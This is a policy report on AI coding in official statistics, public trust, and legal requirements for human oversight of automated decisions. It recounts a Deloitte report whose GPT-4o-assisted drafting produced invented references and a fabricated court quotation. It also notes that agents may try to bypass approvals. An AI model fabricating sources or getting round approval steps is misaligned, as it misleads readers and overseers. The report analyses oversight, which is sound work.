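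In the United States, the polling firm SSRS (2026) asked 1,030 adults in March 2026 how much they trusted federal statistics, and 47 percent said they tended to trust them, down from 53 percent in June 2025. The British and American figures aren't comparable, because the British question was about a statistics office rather than the statistics themselves, and SSRS included people without an opinion in its percentages.

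The decline in American trust is larger than chance would usually produce, but the share who agreed that federal statistics are generally accurate, 42 percent, did not change significantly. Something other than perceived accuracy may therefore have lowered trust. Between the two polls, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after weak employment figures, although the polls cannot show whether this had any effect. The Independent reports that almost half of those in Britain who distrusted official statistics felt that politicians were misrepresenting the figures, a problem that having clerks approve industry codes does not address.

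### Whether AI lowers trust and sign-off restores it

People in OECD countries expect less of government AI than Britons expect of the ONS. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which people across the member countries rated from 0 to 10 their confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. A score of 6 or more counted as confident.

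| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Thirty-five percent of people were confident in none of the six outcomes, which was the most common result. The OECD calls these people "very skeptical", which is too strong, because the group includes anyone who gave only neutral or "don't know" answers. For each outcome, about a quarter of people gave one of those answers.

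Trust in official figures does not seem to extend to government use of AI. In the *Trust Survey 2023* from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), 73 percent of people said government institutions often or always provide trustworthy statistics. Two years later, the CSO's *Artificial Intelligence and Government Use* reported that only 15 percent were confident that government agencies using AI would protect personal data, while 72 percent were not. A household that fears for its data may refuse to take part in a survey, which would make the figures less reliable even if the office coded the remaining answers accurately.

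Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags* reports an April 2025 poll in which 1,000 American adults were asked about using AI-generated "synthetic people" as part of a survey group. Nearly half chose the least comfortable rating. But inventing respondents is very different from coding real people's written answers, so the result is weak evidence of how people would feel about a tool like ClassifAI.

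Experiments are better evidence of what AI does to trust, because they can compare people who know about the AI with people who do not. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, analysts, investment funds and others. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI, however the disclosure was worded. Trust fell even more when a third party exposed the use of AI. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed a news article about a proposed policy to a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. Labelling the article as AI-made lowered its perceived accuracy but did not change support for the policy.

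A statistical office would probably lose some trust by disclosing its use of AI, though perhaps only a little. The participants in these experiments could hardly miss the disclosure, whereas an office usually describes its coding method in a technical note that few people read. The loss would be larger if a newspaper reported the use of AI before the office did.

The most relevant result on sign-off comes from an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). They asked 572 people to judge decisions about the European Union's budget made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. People saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. When politicians decided with AI's help, people rated the process and results about as highly as when politicians decided alone.

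This supports keeping a person involved, but a budget is a poor proxy for a statistical table. Voters have a democratic reason to want elected politicians to decide how to spend public money, but that reason does not apply to a clerk choosing an industry code. Participants also had no cause to doubt that the politicians were really deciding, whereas in the OECD survey 36 percent of people were not confident that humans would keep the final say, almost as many as the 37 percent who were. If an office promises human approval, a third of its public may not believe it.

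General reassurances about AI seem to do little to build trust. The same review describes a 2023 Belgian experiment in which information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust in government projects. Their existing views of government, AI and privacy mattered more.

An office could test whether sign-off affects trust by showing people the same unemployment rate with one of four accounts of how it was made: clerks coded the answers, AI coded them, AI coded them and clerks approved each code, or AI coded them and experts measured the error rate in a random sample. About 1,550 people would have to see each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in trust from 47 to 42 percent. The four versions would need about 6,200 people, six times as many as SSRS interviewed. That is expensive for a poll but cheap compared with paying clerks to approve a million codes a year for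 an effect on trust that nobody has measured.

### False references in a signed report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and IT system that automatically penalise jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* says that the review cost A$440,000 and that the final report, dated 4 July 2025, found widespread issues. Deloitte also supplied a Statement of Assurance, which DEWR published as *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*. The statement lists a review of academic literature among its methods and cites a book on administrative justice by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford.

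Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed errors and alerted the press. ESG Post's *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI-generated errors in report* says he found around 20, including a made-up book attributed to a Sydney University professor and an invented quotation from a judge. The quotation supposedly came from the Federal Court case on Robodebt. DEWR emails show that a reporter had named the Crawford book among the works in doubt, and the *Australian Financial Review* ran the story on 22 August.

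The department put a revised version online on 3 October. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The new version also disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes the stated purpose as "traceability and documentation gaps". That does not obviously include writing footnotes, so the disclosure doesn't fully explain where the false references came from. The department had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own cloud service.

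Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its A$440,000 fee, though Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted it to return the whole amount. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm publicly stresses that people must always review AI output, so it had a rule that someone failed to apply.

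The simplest missing check was having a person open each cited source. Ars Technica, a technology news site, counted 141 entries in the original reference list and 127 in the revised one. If the 14 that disappeared were all fictitious, anyone who spent an afternoon looking up 20 references at random would have had about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. Catching the invented quotation would have taken slightly more work, because the court case is real and a reviewer would have had to read the judgment.

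The department also had a chance to catch the errors. Emails released by DEWR (2025) show that the plan for the final week was for the department to send its edits by the end of Wednesday and for Deloitte to go through them on Thursday. The report would be dated Friday. A client reviewing a report in its last three days is likely to focus on wording, though someone may have checked earlier drafts.

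Even the corrected version did not last. DEWR replaced it on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

The false references did more harm than the refund reflects. The report criticised a system that penalises jobseekers, and the department said the corrections did not change the report's recommendations. But anyone who relies on its findings now has to explain why they still hold when the court quotation had to be removed. The false references may therefore have done the most harm to the jobseekers the review could have helped.

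### A wrong food price and a prompt admission

Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistical office, published a wrong figure in February 2026. It attributed the mistake to human error, and none of the accounts links it to AI. The case therefore shows the harm an ordinary error does and how an office can respond.

The office reported on 17 February that food prices had risen by 2.5 percent in January and by 4.6 percent over the year. The correct figures were 2.1 and 4.2 percent. The index relies partly on checkout data, which replaced hand-collected prices in some supermarkets in 2020 (Figure.NZ). The January calculation used only 18 of the month's 31 days of data from one supermarket provider (NZ Herald, 2026).

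Stats NZ said in a statement quoted by interest.co.nz (2026) that its staff found the error while preparing the February figures. The office published the correction on 17 March, the day the February figures came out. Colin Lynch, the Government Statistician, apologised and announced a review. He later told Radio New Zealand that being transparent was the right thing to do, that the error would not have affected the consumer price index or GDP, and that the review would look for underlying causes in the office's systems.

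"Human error" explains how the days went missing, but not why nothing stopped the calculation. A program that counts the days in each file would have found 18 where it expected 31.

| | Deloitte report | Food price index |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the error | An outside academic | The office's own staff |
| Time until the first correction | 13 weeks from the report's date | 4 weeks |
| How the public learned of it | A newspaper | A statement from the office |
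| What followed | A partial refund, an apology and a second round of corrections | An apology and a review |

Stats NZ handled its mistake much better, but the wrong number had already spread. The supermarket group Foodstuffs (2026) had compared the official 4.6 percent with a 4.0 percent rise in its own prices. The correct figure reduces the gap from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points, so two-thirds of Foodstuffs' apparent advantage came from the error. 1News' *Steak, takeaway coffee, chocolate help drive annual food price increase* (2026) now gives the monthly rise as 2.1 percent and has a correction note, but still includes a quotation calling the "2.5% increase" the largest in four years.

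AI could make corrections harder to spread. Lynch says more and more people get Stats NZ's data through AI search tools, and an OECD article on such tools warns that they have no built-in way to detect revisions. The article cites a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. The OECD also says research has not yet clearly shown how AI tools that stand between a statistical office and the public affect trust in official statistics.

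No survey appears to have measured trust before and after either error. The experiments by Schilke and Reimann suggest that admitting to AI use reduces trust less than being caught, but they did not test mistakes. It is reasonable to expect the same of mistakes, and Lynch evidently did, but nobody has shown it for an official figure.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The public trusts an office when it relies on the office's figures, and the office is trustworthy if it deserves that trust by being competent, honest and reliable. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that more trust in people who don't deserve it helps nobody, so the aim should be well-placed trust.

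Public trust in statistics and their quality can diverge for years. In late 2023, while interviewers were collecting the answers behind the 87 percent figure, ONS suspended the main estimates from its Labour Force Survey because too few people were responding. In the foreword to the UK Statistics Authority's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), the chair says an independent review in 2025 found "deep-seated issues" at ONS. Most of the public had no way of knowing about them. Among people who had used official statistics, 99 percent trusted ONS, compared with 82 percent of others, but this may only mean that people use figures they already trust.

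Sign-off can serve trust in two ways, which need to be tested separately. First, it gives the public someone to hold responsible. This worked in New Zealand, where Lynch had to explain, correct and investigate the error. He is responsible for more than 270 releases a year and hundreds of thousands of data series, so nobody could think he had checked the supermarket's files himself. He was accountable without having approved each input, and would have been equally accountable if a machine had lost the 13 days.

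Second, readers take a signature to mean that somebody has checked the work. Deloitte's report was signed but not properly checked. The signature helped the department get some money back, but it also gave readers a reason not to look up the references themselves, and the errors stayed in until a specialist happened to recognise them. The same can happen in a statistical office if clerks approve codes by reflex. If reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, sign-off could make the figures less accurate while increasing trust in them.

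Sign-off plausibly protects trust by making someone accountable. But where trust rests on the belief that someone has checked the work, sign-off protects it only until people find out that the review does not work. Publishing the error rate in the office's latest audit sample, the share of planted errors its reviewers caught, and a list of past corrections would be better than offering a signature alone. Whether this would raise trust is unknown, but it would give people evidence for deciding how much to trust the office's work.

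A signature also means more if the signer sometimes withholds it. The Office for Statistics Regulation accredits British statistics that meet its code of practice, and its *State of the Statistical System 2026* reports that suspensions and cancellations of accreditation have increased over the past two years. Each one may lower trust in the figures concerned, and should, because it warns users that those figures fall short of the code. It also makes the remaining accreditations more believable. If an office's reviewers have approved every batch of machine-coded answers for years, their approval doesn't help users distinguish good batches from bad ones.

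## Rules that require human oversight

Trust is one reason to keep human sign-off. A simpler reason in many government offices is that the law requires it. Most of these laws protect individuals facing a decision about a benefit, a visa or a penalty, so a statistical office has to work out whether they cover its work.

Requirements for human oversight differ across five sets of binding rules. The EU has Article 14 of its AI Act and Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Canadian departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 on US federal agencies' use of AI.

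| Rule | What triggers it | What people must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A use of AI that the Act classes as high-risk | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Narrow procedural tasks, unless they involve profiling |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision made solely by automated means, with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Take part in the decision, or intervene on request where an exception applies | A contract, a law or explicit consent can permit the decision |
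| UK Act of 2025 | A decision with such an effect and no meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request | Looser rules for police and intelligence services; stricter ones for sensitive data |
| Canada's directive | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | Depends on the impact level, from I to IV | National security systems, experiments, legal rules that need no judgement |
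| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | Oversee the system in a way that suits its use, and offer human review of decisions where appropriate | Small pilots, written waivers, the intelligence services |

### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when a machine decides alone, which gives offices an incentive to add a person in name only. If a person is genuinely involved, neither the article's restrictions nor its right to human intervention applies. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, warns that token review is not enough and that the review has to be timely, meaningful and competent.

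The EU's Court of Justice weakened the incentive in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a benefit officer who always follows the machine's score may not count as the decision-maker.

Under the UK's new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law is more permissive than the old Article 22, which Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes as largely prohibiting such decisions. Since 5 February 2026, an organisation using ordinary personal data may make solely automated decisions, provided that it tells the person about the decision and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data,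 such as health or ethnicity, still need explicit consent or a narrow legal ground.

The law does not define "meaningful", but it requires decision-makers to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can settle particular cases through regulations that Parliament must approve.

Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker, because their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. A clerk who approves 500 cases a day by reflex has that opportunity every time, so those approvals would pass the intelligence test but should fail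 the general one. Michigan's practice of having an employee open a file seconds before the program closed the case should also fail the general test.

### Rules that apply even when a person decides

Canada's directive applies whether or not an officer makes the final decision, which removes the incentive to add a nominal reviewer to avoid the rules. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers even a system that only summarises a client's file for the officer.

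The human role depends on the likely harm. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire that departments fill in, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers place the system at one of four levels. Before amendments in June 2025, systems at levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement, while a person had to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main amendments as changes to transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, so these rules on human involvement probably still apply.

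The US memorandum also applies whether or not a human makes the decision. Before using a high-impact system, a federal body must test it and assess its impact. Someone who had no part in developing the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the body must monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review. OMB gave federal bodies a year to comply, after which they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the requirements.

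A chief AI officer can waive one of these duties in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work, but must certify the waiver again each year. The officer can also exempt limited pilots by certifying them. Canada is stricter on pilots, since its directive covers any whose outputs affect real clients.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a design requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system's provider to make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. It does not require a person to approve each output. The one exception is remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control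 and asylum.

None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as judging who qualifies for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Some of these rules would also miss systems like those that caused harm in Michigan and Australia. OMB's definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people, and the EU Act's preamble makes a similar exclusion. A federal benefit system built like Michigan's could therefore fall outside the US memorandum. Canada's directive covers rule-based systems if they replace human judgement, and Michigan's program did so when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as intent to defraud. Robodebt's averaging replaced an officer's judgement about what somebody had earned each fortnight,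 and no statute prescribed it, though officials might have tried to describe it as a plain calculation, which Canada exempts.

### Australia's unfinished reform

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government, although the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one in July 2023. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025) reports on a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government again announced that it would develop a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

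Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require that people be told when automation had determined an outcome and give staff the power to override that outcome. *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), an article on her website, says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own safeguards.

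Two partial measures apply in the meantime. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's briefing *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that from 10 December 2026 privacy policies must include key details of how an organisation uses automated decisions, though this does not give anyone a right to human review. Parliament also examines new bills that would let a computer make decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026) tells drafters that Senate committees will check whether those decisions call for discretion, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". Officials never asked Parliament to authorise Robodebt's method, but if they had, such a check might have exposed it.

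### One occupation figure under the five rules

Suppose a language model assigns the occupation codes that a statistical office uses to count the nurses in each region, and nobody approves the individual codes. If the model codes 10 percent of one region's 2,000 nurses as care assistants, the office publishes a figure of 1,800. A training fund that pays 1,000 a year for each nurse then gives the region 200,000 a year too little.

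The EU AI Act probably does not apply, because its list of high-risk uses does not include producing statistics. The GDPR protects the nurses' answers as personal data, but Article 22 covers only decisions that significantly affect a particular person, and a nurse whose answer gets the wrong code keeps her job, pay and legal rights. The regulation's preamble also describes statistical purposes as excluding any use of the results or the personal data for decisions about a particular person. Statistics done properly are therefore outside Article 22 almost by definition. The UK's "significant decision" test leads to the same result.

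Canada's guide does not mention official statistics, but it excludes actions that do not affect anyone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as research and programme evaluation. It covers "generating an assessment, score or classification about the client". Whether the directive applies to a classification therefore depends on how the classification is used. The directive would apply if a department used a machine-assigned industry code to decide whether a business qualified for a permit, but not if the code only went into a table.

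The US memorandum leaves more room to argue that it covers official statistics. It applies to effects on an "entity" as well as an individual, and a region that loses money could count as an entity. But the AI's output must be a principal basis for the decision, and one occupation code among thousands hardly qualifies. The argument would be stronger if a model produced the regional total and a formula turned that total into a payment. OMB does not include statistics among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, and the Department of Labor does not class its injury autocoder as high-impact.

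The United States has a separate remedy for published information. M-25-21 reminds federal bodies to follow the Information Quality Act, which lets people affected by official information ask for a correction. The region could request one, but only if someone there suspected the count was wrong.

A nurse has little need for a human to review the code assigned to her. The more serious gap is that the region also falls outside the duties to test the system, monitor it and have someone independent assess it. The Census Bureau's own coding standard, C3, partly fills this gap for an American survey, but an office in another country may have no similar standard.

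### Principles and policies written for statistics

The UN's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, are the broadest rules that do apply to the nurse count. They predate language models and do not require human approval of outputs. The second principle requires statistical bodies to choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, including scientific principles and professional ethics. An office that lets a supplier replace its coding model without a new evaluation would struggle to show that it had chosen its method on those grounds. The sixth principle allows individual data to be used only for statistical purposes, which helps prevent a wrong code from being used against the respondent.

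UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, has a framework specifically for AI in statistics, developed by its group on modernising official statistics. UNECE describes it as practical guidance built on principles such as fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, according to the Living Library, a digest of governance research. Validity is the most relevant to the nurse count, because a coding system that is transparent and has a named owner can still undercount a region. Because the framework is guidance, it gives the region no right to a correction.

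Ukraine's State Statistics Service is writing its own AI policy. Interfax-Ukraine reported on 4 December 2026 that the draft covers automatic coding, detecting errors, linking data, writing program code and answering users' questions. Staff would use only approved tools, specialists would keep control of the results, and the service would tell users when AI had helped produce official statistics. The service will present the final text after internal discussion and formal approval.

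"Control of the results" could mean approving every code or only checking totals and samples, because the Ukrainian word *kontrol* covers both authority and checking. The difference will matter when Ukraine moves to a new industry classification on 1 January 2027. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its injury classification, clerks had to go back to doing a substantial share of the coding themselves. In the first months of 2027, a general promise of control would be far less useful than a policy that states how many machine-assigned codes specialists will recheck and what error rate will stop the system.

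### Approval rules for AI agents

Australia has detailed guidance for AI agents in government but no law on automated decisions. In June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency announced its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which sets out best practice that government bodies using agents "are expected to apply". The addendum covers agents whether or not they make decisions about individuals, so it would apply to a statistical pipeline like the Urban Institute's prototype for court data.

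The DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle* has some criteria that offices "must" meet and others that they "should" meet. An office must make a person accountable for its agents' decisions and keep a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". The guidance also includes human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions.

The bounded planning criteria in the DTA's *Design* require an office to give each agent a narrow scope and only the access it needs, prevent it from granting itself more, and build in fail-safes such as automatic rollback and a kill switch. But they only recommend approval before an agent uses a high-impact tool, rules for escalating cases, and safeguards that stop an agent from bypassing approvals. The addendum is therefore firmer about limits that software can enforce than about asking a person first. This priority is sensible, given how persistent some agents are. Still, the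 safeguards against bypassing approvals should be mandatory, because requiring approval doesn't control an agent that can skip it.

In the court pipeline, the agent could therefore convert and weight files within fixed permissions, while a person could stop a figure before publication, which is irreversible. The office might not have to require approval for every release.

The DTA's guidance is less clear about routine coding. Its DTA background page describes three kinds of oversight:

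- **In the loop:** a person approves sensitive actions in advance, such as payments or mass notifications.
- **On the loop:** a person watches the system in real time and can pause or override it.
- **Out of the loop:** people carry out periodic audits and check samples afterwards.

An audit sample of machine-coded answers belongs to the last kind, but only the first two kinds satisfy the mandatory criterion. Taken literally, the criterion would require an office that used an agent to code a million answers to have someone watch the agent work, even if a random recheck would find more errors. The DTA could fix this by accepting measured audits for actions that staff can easily reverse.

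The guidance also relies heavily on explanations, and suggests prompting a model to think step by step and recording its reasoning. This record can help staff trace a fault but, like ClassifAI's written reasons, it cannot replace checking the code.

International discussion is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, officials from several countries in an OECD working group on agents in government published *Governing with agentic AI*, which states their own views. They expect agents to be valuable but think that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. They describe a person setting an agent's goal and boundaries instead of directing each step, which is close to approving rules instead of outputs. This description does not say who checks that the boundaries work.

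### Evidence that oversight works

The weakest rules require only that a person be present or have an opportunity to intervene. The UK's test for the intelligence services is the clearest example. Before the 2025 amendments, Canada's rule for levels III and IV required a person to make the final decision. An office could meet that requirement with a reviewer who almost never disagreed with the machine's output.

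The general UK test concerns the quality of human involvement but includes no way to measure it. An office could defend its reviewers by showing that they had the time, training and authority to change results, and critics could reply that the reviewers changed almost nothing.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective, and compliance tests will be complex to develop. The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that providers have to enable awareness of it. A warning on the screen might meet that duty without helping anyone catch a wrong answer.

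Several rules require evidence of how the AI itself performs. The US memorandum requires testing that reflects real-world outcomes. In Australia, the DTA's *Evaluate* requires offices to test agents against unexpected inputs, and its *Monitor* requires continuous monitoring in use. These tests could show that a coding model is wrong in 6 percent of cases, but not whether its reviewers catch 60 percent of those errors or 10 percent.

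M-25-21 comes closest to requiring tests of reviewers, because it calls for periodic "training, assessment, and oversight" of the people who interpret and act on an AI's output. It does not specify what the assessment should measure. A federal office could meet the requirement by planting errors in the output and reporting the share that staff caught, or by giving staff a short quiz after a training video.

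None of the five binding rules clearly requires an office to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct answers they change to wrong ones. British ministers have the power to define meaningful human involvement, so they could require something close to this without a new Act. For example, they could make regulations under which an approval does not count if the reviewer cannot see the evidence, or if the office has never tested whether its reviewers notice wrong answers.
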